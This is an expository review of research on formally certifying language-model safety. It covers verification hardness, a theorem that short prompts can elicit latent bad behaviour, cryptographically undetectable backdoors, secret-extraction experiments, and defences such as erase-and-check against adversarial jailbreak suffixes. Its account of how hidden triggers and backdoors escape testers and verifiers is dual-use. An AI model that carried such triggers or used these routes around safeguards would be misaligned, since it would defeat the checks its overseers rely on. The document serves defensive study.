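This method fails when a second head is added. The condition becomes c + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂ > 0, and clearing the denominators leaves products such as A₁B₂, so the best choice at one position depends on the choices at all the others. Feng and Stiller prove that exact certification is then co-NP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. That proof relies on cases where the two outputs are almost tied. Feng and Stiller also prove the result without near-ties for two successive attention layers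 with one head each. These models all accept the same number of prompts and differ only in how they combine tokens.

### Whether an algorithm could settle every case

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, consider the more general question of whether a given transformer, which reads a text and either accepts or rejects it, accepts any text at all. If accepting stands for violating the specification, a verifier has to show that the transformer accepts none. They prove that the problem is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, which take inputs of any length and calculate with numbers of any size. This means that no algorithm, however long it runs, can give the right answer for every such encoder.

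The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to decide whether tiles from a given set can fill a triangle of some size, starting with one given tile and ending with another, under rules about which tiles may lie next to or above each other. No algorithm can do this for every set of tiles. But for any set, one can build a four-layer transformer that checks a proposed solution written out row by row. Its first two layers work out the row and column of each tile, the third compares each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth collects the results. The transformer accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a transformer accepts some text could also solve the puzzle for every set of tiles.

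These encoders give all their attention to the highest-scoring tokens, but real models use softmax, which the 2024 proof did not cover. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), by Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, extends the result to softmax using an even simpler model, with two softmax layers and no information about word order. This model can count how often each token occurs and test polynomial equations in the counts. For example, it might accept a text only if x² − 2y² = 1, where x is the number of a's and y the number of b's, so three a's and two b's would pass. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide whether an arbitrary transformer of this kind accepts any text at all. Models that write out intermediate steps before they answer are no easier to analyse, since *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*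 (2025) proves that they can in principle carry out any computation.

Actual computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem decidable. A transformer with fixed-width arithmetic can distinguish only finitely many situations. Sälzer and colleagues showed in 2024 that if its position information is also periodic, any very long text it accepts contains stretches that can be removed without changing whether the model accepts it. So if the transformer accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model, and an algorithm can stop searching at that length. This puts the problem in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time.

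If the position information can take any form, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in that class. This proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, which almost everyone believes is also true of NP-hard problems but no one has proved. The situation is worse in a slightly different fixed-precision model, in which each token attends to exactly one other position. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) found that the shortest text such a model accepts can be doubly exponentially long, roughly 2^(2^N) tokens for a model of size N.

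### What a fixed context window changes

The context window, which limits the length of a prompt, makes the problem decidable and those doubly exponential texts irrelevant. According to Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, the remaining finite problem is still NP-complete if one measures running time against the size of the model and the length of the window.

The inability claim is probably harder than that, because it concerns the probability that a response reveals something. For every prompt, a verifier has to work out what share of all possible random draws ends in a leak. Feng and Stiller prove that this combination of counting and searching is complete for co-NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe is much harder than co-NP. The problem drops back to co-NP if the model makes a single random draw at the end from a table of probabilities, but in a language model each draw influences the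 next.

Like the theorem about ReLU networks, these are worst-case results, so a particular model might still have an easy proof. But testing every prompt is infeasible, because a 100,000-token window allows about 10^500,000 of them.

Feng and Stiller tested every prompt in a set small enough to search exhaustively. They used versions of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, that had memorised invented 16-character secrets and then been trained to refuse to reveal them. Each prompt had four parts, such as the user's claimed role and the requested form of output, with eight options for each part. This gave 4,096 prompts per secret. Of 48 pairs of a secret and a model version, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. In 13 of those 30, at most seven of the 4,096 prompts produced a leak. Someone who tried 256 random prompts would, on average, see no leak from 41% of the leaking pairs.

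The other 18 pairs had a real certificate, though only for the 4,096 prompts. An automated search that could write its own prompts extracted the secret from one of these pairs. That pair's certificate also depended on running the prompts one at a time. When the researchers ran the same 4,096 prompts in groups of eight, one prompt produced a leak, presumably because grouping changes how the hardware rounds.

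### A theorem about prompts that bring out unwanted behaviour

The results so far show that it is hard to rule out a bad prompt, not that one exists. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions one always does. They treat the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of two components,

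P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. "Badly" refers to a score between −1 and +1 for each sentence. A prompt shifts the weights in the same way that evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of P₋ are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

So a text that P₋ is much more likely to produce than P₊ moves the whole model toward P₋. Suppose that the two components stay distinguishable, in the sense that each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than β to the logarithm of the ratio on average. The odds then grow by a factor of roughly e^β per sentence. If P₋ never scores above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt, there is a prompt of

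(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's expected score for the next sentence below γ + ε.

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad component rarer only slightly increases the prompt length needed to elicit bad behavior. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for the Llama models they examined. With values of 20 and 5, P₋ has a starting weight of about one in 500 million, but five sentences are enough for ε = 0.1. Making P₋ another thousand times rarer adds less than a sentence and a half, as does generating a thousand responses and keeping the best-behaved one. A preset instruction to behave well increases the length guaranteed to suffice roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length.

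Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so the experiment used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat fine-tuned to be disagreeable. When the original model was given sentences from the copy, its behaviour moved toward the copy's at about the predicted rate, with a turning point after roughly three sentences. Meta's default instruction delayed that point by about one sentence. This is decent support for the mechanism, but the copy is only a stand-in for P₋, and disagreeableness, unlike designing a pathogen, is an attitude that any chat model can easily imitate.

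How far the theorem weakens an inability claim depends on the theorem's assumptions. It requires α to be positive, which is a mild assumption. It also requires P₋ to behave badly after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text gets, which is much more demanding. The paper's abstract says the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, which is too broad if taken literally. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a positive probability, so even an untrained network would very rarely produce correct instructions for a weapon by luck. The theorem does not apply to that network, because it has no component that produces them reliably. The theorem is a good reason to expect that some short prompt will extract the instructions from a model that knows them and has merely learned to refuse, but it gives no reason to expect such a prompt for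 a model that never had the knowledge.

Almost any model will output dangerous text if the user includes the text in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. Feng and Stiller note that a judge who sees only the output would count this as a leak. Taken literally, a claim that a model won't leak dangerous text on "any query" is therefore false for every model that can copy, so a sensible specification has to exclude prompts that already contain the answer.

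Later work replaces some of these assumptions with others. *Mission Impossible* (2024) drops the lasting mixture and assumes that an attacker can shift the model's output distribution a limited distance toward harmful responses by changing the query. A successful attack then exists with high probability unless the distribution is concentrated in an extremely safe area. This assumes much of what one would like to know, which is how far rewording can shift a given model. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) considers models whose training makes harmful responses less likely but never impossible, together with filters that have limited computing power. In its experiments, stronger filters reduced harmful output but did not eliminate it. The paper treats the remaining rates as evidence of persistent risk, not as a proven minimum. These arguments do not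 rule out systems that make certain outputs impossible, and guarantees that avoid covering the input space work by building such systems.

### Hidden triggers

A tester has some chance of finding the unwanted behaviour in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, because it appears after a few encouraging sentences. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can also contain behaviour that nobody can find without a secret key. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a network that approves or rejects loan applications. The network does well on every test the bank runs, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount.

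One way to build this uses a digital signature scheme. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can forge one in a reasonable time without the secret key. The company adds a check to the network for whether certain digits of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the network gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester who can run both the original and the altered network will not find an input on which they differ, although a great many exist. Even seeing some of the company's doctored applications would not help the tester make a new one.

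Someone who read the weights might notice the signature check. For two simple families of networks, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays hidden even from such a reader. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering.

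In the backdoored network, every input has a close neighbour that gets a different answer, so a sound verifier can never certify that answers stay the same within that distance. If a fast verifier could certify honest networks from the same training algorithm, it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the assumptions rule out. It must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest networks too. This argument applies only to training methods that allow such a backdoor. Methods designed to produce easily verified networks evidently do not allow one within the certified distance, since verifiers certify many of their networks quickly.

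In a language model, the trigger could be a string of twenty random tokens, one of 10^100 possibilities. Certificates for regions that do not contain the string would all be correct, but no number of them would rule out the trigger. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests, which may be unable to distinguish models that differ only on untested inputs. A proof is much better than a test inside the region it covers, but it is no more informative than a test about inputs outside that region.

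The argument holds even without a malicious trainer. The backdoors show that such models exist and that inspection cannot always rule them out. In Feng and Stiller's experiment, a milder version arose without any hidden trigger, in the pairs that leaked on only a few of 4,096 prompts. Extending a guarantee from certified regions to all other prompts therefore requires an assumption about the model.

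### Assumptions that could extend a certificate

If we knew that the model was smooth, meaning that replacing one token never changes the probability of a leak by more than L, then a certificate for one prompt would extend to every prompt k replacements away, with kL added to the bound. Extending a certificate of zero leak probability from one ten-token prompt to all ten-token prompts, at an allowed risk of one in a million, would require L to be at most one in ten million. Such a smoothness bound would be enough, but it is also a claim about all prompts, and there is no reason to think it is easier to prove than the original one. Assuming it without proof amounts to assuming that the model has no hidden triggers, because a trigger that checks for a signature can change its result when a single token changes.

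A developer can also make a network's output change more smoothly with its input by adding random noise to the input and averaging the results. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this neutralises a backdoor if the defender knows how far the doctored inputs are from ordinary ones. However, an attacker who knows how much noise is added can plant a trigger that requires a larger change to the input. In the extreme case, the noise needed to defeat the backdoor would make the network useless.

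Knowing how a model was trained can help a defender rule out some backdoors. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. If ordinary training can install a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. These attackers cannot install rules that are too hard to learn, such as a signature check. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

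The defender in this result needs examples already marked as triggers or non-triggers, which someone looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that one exists. The defender also has to know that the attacker used no other route. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers from a trustworthy source, though producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training. Even this would exclude only tampering, because an honestly trained model can still have failures that nobody planted.

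One might instead limit what kind of function the model could be. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which an attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that it changes on that input and on at most a fraction ε of all others. The defender then sees one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is roughly ε times the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of a large network is huge, but a secret twenty-token string is so rare that the defender would still win.

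The outcome changes when computing power is limited to realistic levels. An efficient defence exists for any kind of function that is efficient to learn, but under certain cryptographic assumptions none exists for general circuits of polynomial size. It is unclear where trained language models fall between these cases. The defence also checks inputs one at a time as they arrive, so it could flag a dangerous prompt but would not certify beforehand that there are none.

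An explanation of how a model computes its answers is the assumption that comes closest to what an inability claim needs, because one can check it against the weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A proof that runs a model on all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs takes about 2^47 operations and establishes an average accuracy of 99.92%. The researchers found that the attention head attends most to the largest numbers and copies what it attends to. A proof that used part of this explanation took only 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. It still covered every input, because the researchers could use the explanation to identify a few cases that stood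 in for the rest.

Shorter proofs guaranteed lower accuracy. One with about two million operations guaranteed 70.2%, and some variants guaranteed only a few correct answers in a million. This is because no explanation accounted for everything in the weights, and a proof must allow for the worst possible effect of whatever is unexplained. These worst cases compound from one component to the next, much as interval bounds do from layer to layer, and these models had only one layer with one attention head. Average accuracy is also a weaker property than the absence of a capability, because someone looking for a dangerous answer needs only one input that produces it. A guarantee of 95.3% allows failures on almost 800,000 of the 17 million inputs.

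## Certificates for finite sets of edited sentences

A certificate for one region of prompts can't be reliably extended to all the others, so its value depends on the region it covers. For text, the simplest region is a list containing one sentence and every sentence that can be made from it by permitted edits, such as synonym swaps, typing errors or added words. Anyone can check whether a given sentence is on the list, so it is clear what the certificate covers.

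### Lists of permitted words

Let a sentence x consist of the words x₁, …, x_L, and let S(x, i) be the set of words permitted at position i, including the original word. The input region is

B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i }.

The number of possible edited sentences is the product of the number of choices for each word, so it grows exponentially with sentence length. Twenty words with four choices each give about a trillion sentences. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used IMDB, a collection of film reviews that a classifier labels positive or negative. They allowed up to eight near-synonyms for each word and excluded swaps that made the text much less plausible as English. The median review had 10^31 variants, and the maximum was 10^271.

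The permitted edits should not change the right answer, because the certificate applies the original sentence's label to every edited version. Jia and colleagues therefore tied each list of substitutes to the original word. When they tested counting synonyms of synonyms as equivalent, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This means a developer cannot extend the certificate much further by chaining small edits.

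### Boxes and simplexes

Take the three-word review "funny moving film", and suppose that the permitted words are funny, comic or amusing in first place, moving or touching in second, and film or movie in third. That makes 12 sentences. An invented classifier represents each word by two numbers:

- funny (2, 1), comic (1, 0), amusing (3, 2)
- moving (2, 0), touching (1, 0)
- film (1, 0), movie (0, 0)

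It subtracts the second number from the first for each word, adds up the results and classifies the review as positive if the total is above zero. The original review scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The lowest-scoring of the 12 sentences, "funny touching movie", scores 2, so all 12 are positive.

Jia and colleagues enclose the vectors of the permitted words at each position in the smallest box that contains them, then propagate intervals through the network. In the example, the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2 in the box for the first word. The box therefore contains the point (1, 2), which is not the vector of any word and would contribute −1. The lower limit on the total is −1 + 1 + 0 = 0, so the proof fails.

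The remedy is to train the network so that it is easier to verify. The training penalizes the worst case that the intervals allow and also learns a transformation of the word vectors that makes the boxes fit more closely. In the example, storing the difference between the two numbers as a single number would be enough. Without the learned transformation, none of the convolutional networks tested could be trained to a certified accuracy above 52.2% on the reviews used for development.

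A box cannot express a limit on the number of edits, because it always includes the sentence in which every word has changed. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a simplex to allow at most δ edits. Its corners are the original sentence and every sentence with exactly one edit. For δ greater than 1, each edited corner is moved δ times as far from the original. A sentence with δ edits is the average of δ of these stretched corners, so it lies inside the simplex.

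With one permitted edit, the corners in the example score 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, so the lower limit is 3. With three permitted edits, stretching lowers it to 4 − 3 = 1. This is below the true minimum of 2 but still proves the property that the box could not. In a real network, the simplex gives tight limits only for the first layer, and later layers use ordinary intervals. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks.

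They also considered typing errors that replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 variants with up to three such errors, and changing "seen" to "sern" changed one classifier's prediction from negative to positive. Each sentence has at most 1.4 million variants, few enough to test them all and measure how much an attack misses. One network, trained on examples from an attack program, classified 74.9% of sentences correctly when the same program attacked it, but it classified every variant correctly for only 25.8% of sentences.

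### Random substitution

Both methods need access to the network's layers, and their limits get looser in deeper networks. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) only needs to run the classifier. It replaces each word with a random one from a pool of related words, classifies many copies of the sentence made this way and takes the most common label. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the original classifier.

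The proof compares the pools. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of its pool that the word at position i has in common with the pool of any of its synonyms. If an attacker swaps synonyms anywhere in the sentence, the probability of each label changes by at most

Q = 1 − q₁q₂…q_L.

The label is therefore safe if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2Q.

In the three-word review, suppose each pool has 100 words. "Funny" shares at least 95 of them with each of its synonyms, "moving" shares 90 with "touching", and "film" and "movie" have the same pool. Then Q = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.145. If 80% of the random copies of the original get the label "positive", so will at least 65.5% of the random copies of whichever of the 12 sentences the attacker chooses. Since the 80% is estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

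Larger pools overlap more but preserve less of the sentence's meaning. With pools of 20 words, a convolutional network classified 88.5% of IMDB reviews correctly and was certifiably correct on 65.6%. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with 1,000 words they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%.

The table compares the three methods' main results from 2019 and 2020. SST is a collection of sentences from film reviews, and BERT is a pretrained language encoder. The last column shows the share of texts whose label was proved correct for every permitted edit, except in the SST rows, where the researchers tried every variant.

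| Data and edits | Model and training | Unedited | Under attack | Every edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, synonyms | Convolutional network, ordinary training | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, synonyms | Convolutional network, trained with boxes | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SST, up to three typos | Convolutional network, ordinary training | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, up to three typos | Convolutional network, trained with simplexes | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
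| IMDB, synonyms | BERT, ordinary training | 91% | 20.1% | not reported |
| IMDB, synonyms | BERT, random substitution | not reported | not reported | 87.35% |

The 0.1% for ordinary training partly reflects loose bounds, and a better verifier might prove more. For networks trained with boxes or simplexes, the last two columns nearly agree, so a stronger attack could find few additional errors. Certification can also be much faster than attack. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took over three hours.

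### Results since 2020

The latest method for synonym swaps dates from June 2026. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which limits how steeply a network's output can change with its input. They add a limit on curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. If Mᵢⱼ is the limit on the slope of output i with respect to input number j, and Tᵢⱼₖ is the corresponding limit on curvature, then changing the input by δ changes output i by at most

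Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

Training penalizes both M and T. M already limits the slope everywhere between the two inputs, so the first sum is a valid limit on its own, and adding the second sum can only loosen it. If penalizing curvature helps, it must do so by producing a better network.

On IMDB, a recurrent network trained this way correctly classified 88.4% of unedited reviews and withstood three attack programs in 85.6% to 92.4% of cases. An ordinary network of the same kind withstood them in at most 1.6% of cases. On Yahoo! Answers, a task of sorting questions into ten topics, a convolutional network correctly classified 63.3% of unedited questions and withstood the attacks in 88.6% to 90.7% of cases.

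Bouri and colleagues call the 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", but they did not prove it. It is the share of 1,000 questions on which an attack failed, and they selected only questions that the network had already classified correctly. If the questions that the network gets wrong without any attack were included, its accuracy under attack would be about 57%.

The comparison with older methods is also doubtful. The paper lists an attacked accuracy of about 76% for box training on IMDB, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured over all reviews. Counting only correctly classified reviews should give about 93%. If the older figures include reviews misclassified before any attack, S-GBT loses its lead over its predecessor in every test. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence of resistance to particular attacks, but they do not replace the proved accuracies from 2019 and 2020.

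For larger models, certificates cover only a few words. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-3.5 as a classifier and certified an average of 1.58 changed words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news items and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. These numbers are so small partly because the certificates are meant to allow any replacement word. The counts apply to a shortened version of each text, in which a language model has kept only the most important words. Changing one word of the original could change which words the model keeps, so the guarantee does not apply to the text the user typed.

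Some certificates allow other kinds of edit. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, proved that for some IMDB reviews, replacing one word with any other leaves the label unchanged. *RS-Del* (2023) covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. It randomly deletes parts of copies of the input before classifying them, which often removes an inserted word. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses random deletion to certify text classifiers. For regions of comparable size, it did better on three of four datasets than a method that masks random words.

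### Erase-and-check

A dangerous request often gets past a model's safeguards when the user adds a string of apparent gibberish. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a defence against such additions called erase-and-check. The procedure runs a safety filter, which classifies prompts as harmful or safe, on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

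Let P be a harmful request that the filter recognizes, and let α be any added text of at most d tokens. When the procedure has removed exactly as many tokens as α contains, it is left with P, and the filter flags it. So it always rejects P + α. For a whole collection of harmful requests, the share that it rejects after any such addition is at least the share that the filter recognizes without one:

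E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[filter(P)] for every α of at most d tokens.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible additions of 20 tokens, and erase-and-check covers them all with 21 runs of the filter. A filter built from Llama 2 recognized 92% of 520 harmful requests, so its certified rate is also 92%. A smaller filter, based on the language encoder DistilBERT and trained for the task, recognized all of 120 test requests. Without erase-and-check, an attack program reduced the smaller filter's detection rate from 100% to zero by adding only 12 tokens.

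If the attacker can insert text anywhere, the procedure has to try more erasures. A 40-token prompt has 611 versions to check if the attacker may have added one block of up to 20 tokens, and about 4.6 million if the attacker may have scattered up to six tokens through it. For a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows in proportion to d for additions at the end, nd for one block, (nd)^k for k blocks and n^d for scattered tokens. With the smaller filter and short prompts, checking for one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds on average, while checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

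The certified rate does not depend on d, but it means little without the number of false alarms, because a filter that flagged everything would have a certified rate of 100%. Each further check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. When checking for additions of up to 20 tokens at the end, the Llama 2 version still accepted 97% of harmless prompts, but its accuracy fell faster when it had to check for insertions elsewhere.

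Erase-and-check will unavoidably reject some harmless prompts, because its guarantee covers every addition to a harmful one. For example, the test set includes the harmful request "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb". Adding two words turns this into a harmless request for a tutorial on how to make a bomb disposal robot, but erase-and-check will reject that too if its filter recognizes the shorter request.

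The guarantee also depends entirely on the filter recognizing P. If the attacker rewords the request, the procedure can recover only the reworded version, and nothing in the theorem implies that the filter will flag it. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work.

### From labels to written answers

Nearly all these certificates are for classifiers that choose among a few labels. When a model generates text, changing the first token can alter everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out that a certificate for one token assumes that the earlier tokens stay the same. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100 possible responses of 100 tokens. Jia and colleagues left open whether intervals could give useful bounds for models that produce sequences.

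It is also less clear what a certificate should prove for a generated response than for a film review, where the label should stay the same. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, where no token of the response changes, from validity, where the response never falls in a stated harmful set. If a cleaning tip changes to begin with "To" instead of "You", it is unstable but may still be valid, whereas a tip that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia is invalid. An inability claim requires validity, so it needs an oracle to define the harmful set. Ghitu and Wicker certify both properties against changes to the training data, not to the prompt.

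A simpler approach is to reduce the response to one of two labels, refusal or compliance. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, do this with Llama 3. They keep the system's own instructions fixed, hide random tokens of the user's message, and take a vote over many such copies. If the message has N tokens, of which k stay visible, and an attacker changes R of them, the probability that a copy shows none of the changed tokens is

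P₀ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

They certify a prompt against R changes if the leading label is ahead by more than 1 − 2P₀, but this condition is too weak. Suppose each copy keeps five of ten tokens visible, so that P₀ is one half for a single change and any lead is enough. A model that refuses whenever it sees one alarming word, and on a few other copies, will refuse slightly more than half the time. Replacing that word makes the model comply with almost every copy, even though the condition certified the prompt against one change. A sound condition would require a lead of more than 2(1 − P₀), which has the same form as SAFER's 2Q. The formula does not affect the measured results, in which the defence reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

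The certificate for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that changes random characters, assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate declines gradually as more characters change. It proposes a weaker assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after at least k changes. This is more realistic, but the certificate still covers only attacks that satisfy the assumption.

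### What the lists cover in an inability claim

A developer with a list of known dangerous requests can use these methods to prove that a filter catches each one under every listed edit. The proof is exact, and it holds even against attack programs that nobody has written yet, as long as they use only those edits. This is an advantage over testing, as the typing-error experiment showed. However, the guarantee covers only the filter, not the information stored in the model.

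The larger problem is that the list omits many requests. It does not include new requests, and it includes translations of old ones only if someone has added them. When a request is spread over several messages, the filter may not recognize any of them. Oblique questions, such as ones that describe the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa without naming her, are just as hard to cover. Erasing words from such a question will never produce her name, and no ordinary synonym list would connect her name with the description.

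Permitting more edits helps only up to a point. Advice to mix bleach with water differs by one word from advice to mix it with ammonia, so a list that permits swapping those words would require the same label for a safe text and a dangerous one. For harmful requests, a developer can accept some unnecessary refusals, but a longer list produces more of them.

In an inability argument, discrete certificates could extend the evidence from each tested prompt to a neighbourhood that may contain 10^90 prompts. Evaluators would still have to judge whether the dangerous requests people will actually make fall within these neighbourhoods, and someone who knows which edits the certificates cover can deliberately write a request outside them.

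## Certificates for regions of embedding space

A proof over a region of embedding space, where a model represents text as vectors, covers any text that lies inside the region, including text that nobody has written. Ranges of numbers define the region, so certifying it does not require a list of edited sentences. However, the regions that verifiers can handle around a prompt are mostly too small to reach even one other token.

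### From tokens to vectors

A model can't be run on every possible string, so *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that a proof about a large set of strings is practical only if the set has a compact description that the verifier can calculate with. A range of numbers is one such description, and a language model calculates with token embeddings, which are vectors of numbers. The verifier can therefore treat the embeddings as the input and use the same norm balls and bound propagation as for images. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) took this approach, and most later work on verifying transformers has followed it.

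If e(t) is the embedding of token t, a prompt of n tokens is a single point, (e(t₁), …, e(tₙ)), in a space of n × d dimensions, where d is the length of each vector. If a region contains the points of all prompts of length n, a proof over the region covers all those prompts, and an inability claim for that length would follow from it. A ball of radius ε around one prompt t contains another prompt t′ of the same length only if

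‖e(t′ᵢ) − e(tᵢ)‖ ≤ ε at every position i,

where the double bars stand for the largest difference in any one coordinate. If ε is smaller than the distance from each of the prompt's tokens to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, the ball contains exactly one text, the original prompt. The proof still covers infinitely many points, but as far as text is concerned, running the model once on that prompt would have been just as informative.

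Images do not have this problem, because every point near a photograph is also a picture. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a geometric region and the sentences it should represent. They work with encoders that turn a whole sentence into one vector. These encoders have no inverse, so it is hard to find out which sentences a region contains. They also found that a verifier can prove more of the balls when the balls are smaller, but smaller balls contain fewer unseen sentences.

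### Certifying attention with zonotopes

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) applies embedding-space certificates to pretrained language models with up to 355 million parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by working out what its parts do. They might observe, for example, that one attention head attends mainly to earlier copies of the current word. Such observations usually come from single inputs, and Zhang and colleagues want to prove that they hold throughout a ball in embedding space.

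They describe the ball with a zonotope, which is the set of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ,

where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors, and each α can take any value from −1 to 1. All the neurons share the same α's, so terms can cancel, as they do in CROWN. Attention also multiplies queries by keys, and for this the method uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of α's. Suppose a query entry is 1 + α and a key entry is 1 − α. Intervals put both entries between 0 and 2, and hence their product between 0 and 4. A polynomial zonotope keeps the product as 1 − α², which lies between 0 and 1.

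A constrained polynomial zonotope adds equations that the values must satisfy, such as the rule that attention weights add up to one. In an example from the paper, three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. These ranges alone would allow the second weight to equal the first. But the three lower limits add up to one, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always gets the most attention.

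Zhang and colleagues certify three properties of a head:

- The same token, or the same few tokens, always receive the most attention.
- The attention on some chosen tokens never falls below a threshold.
- The entropy of the weights, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention, stays within stated limits.

The first property is easiest to check when it concerns a single top token. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the verifier can ignore it and show only that the top score stays higher than every other score.

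The polynomials gain terms with every layer. When Zhang and colleagues carried them through GPT-2 small one operation at a time, they could not certify anything in the second layer. They therefore replace all the layers before the one of interest with a linear approximation around the original input. For an eight-token input to GPT-2 small, this approximation has 6,144 directions. They keep the 128 largest and add an error term to cover the other directions and the curvature that the linear approximation misses.

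### Results, and which of them are proofs

The table shows the main results. The last column gives the share of cases in which an attack program found no violation, so the share that actually have no violation cannot be higher.

| Model | What stays the same | Radius | Certified | No violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) | Top token, second attention layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
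| BERT-tiny | Sentiment label | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2 small (124 million) | Top token, first attention layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small | Top token, second attention layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small | Most likely next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | Top token, second attention layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

The new method is a large improvement on CROWN, which certified only 0.2% of the second-layer cases in GPT-2 small and 0.8% in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model. It takes 0.7 seconds on a BERT-tiny input but about 45 minutes on an eight-token input to GPT-2 medium. The 41.1% result for GPT-2 medium comes from only three such inputs. Doubling the radius reduces it to 13.5%, although the attack still finds no violation in 83.1% of cases.

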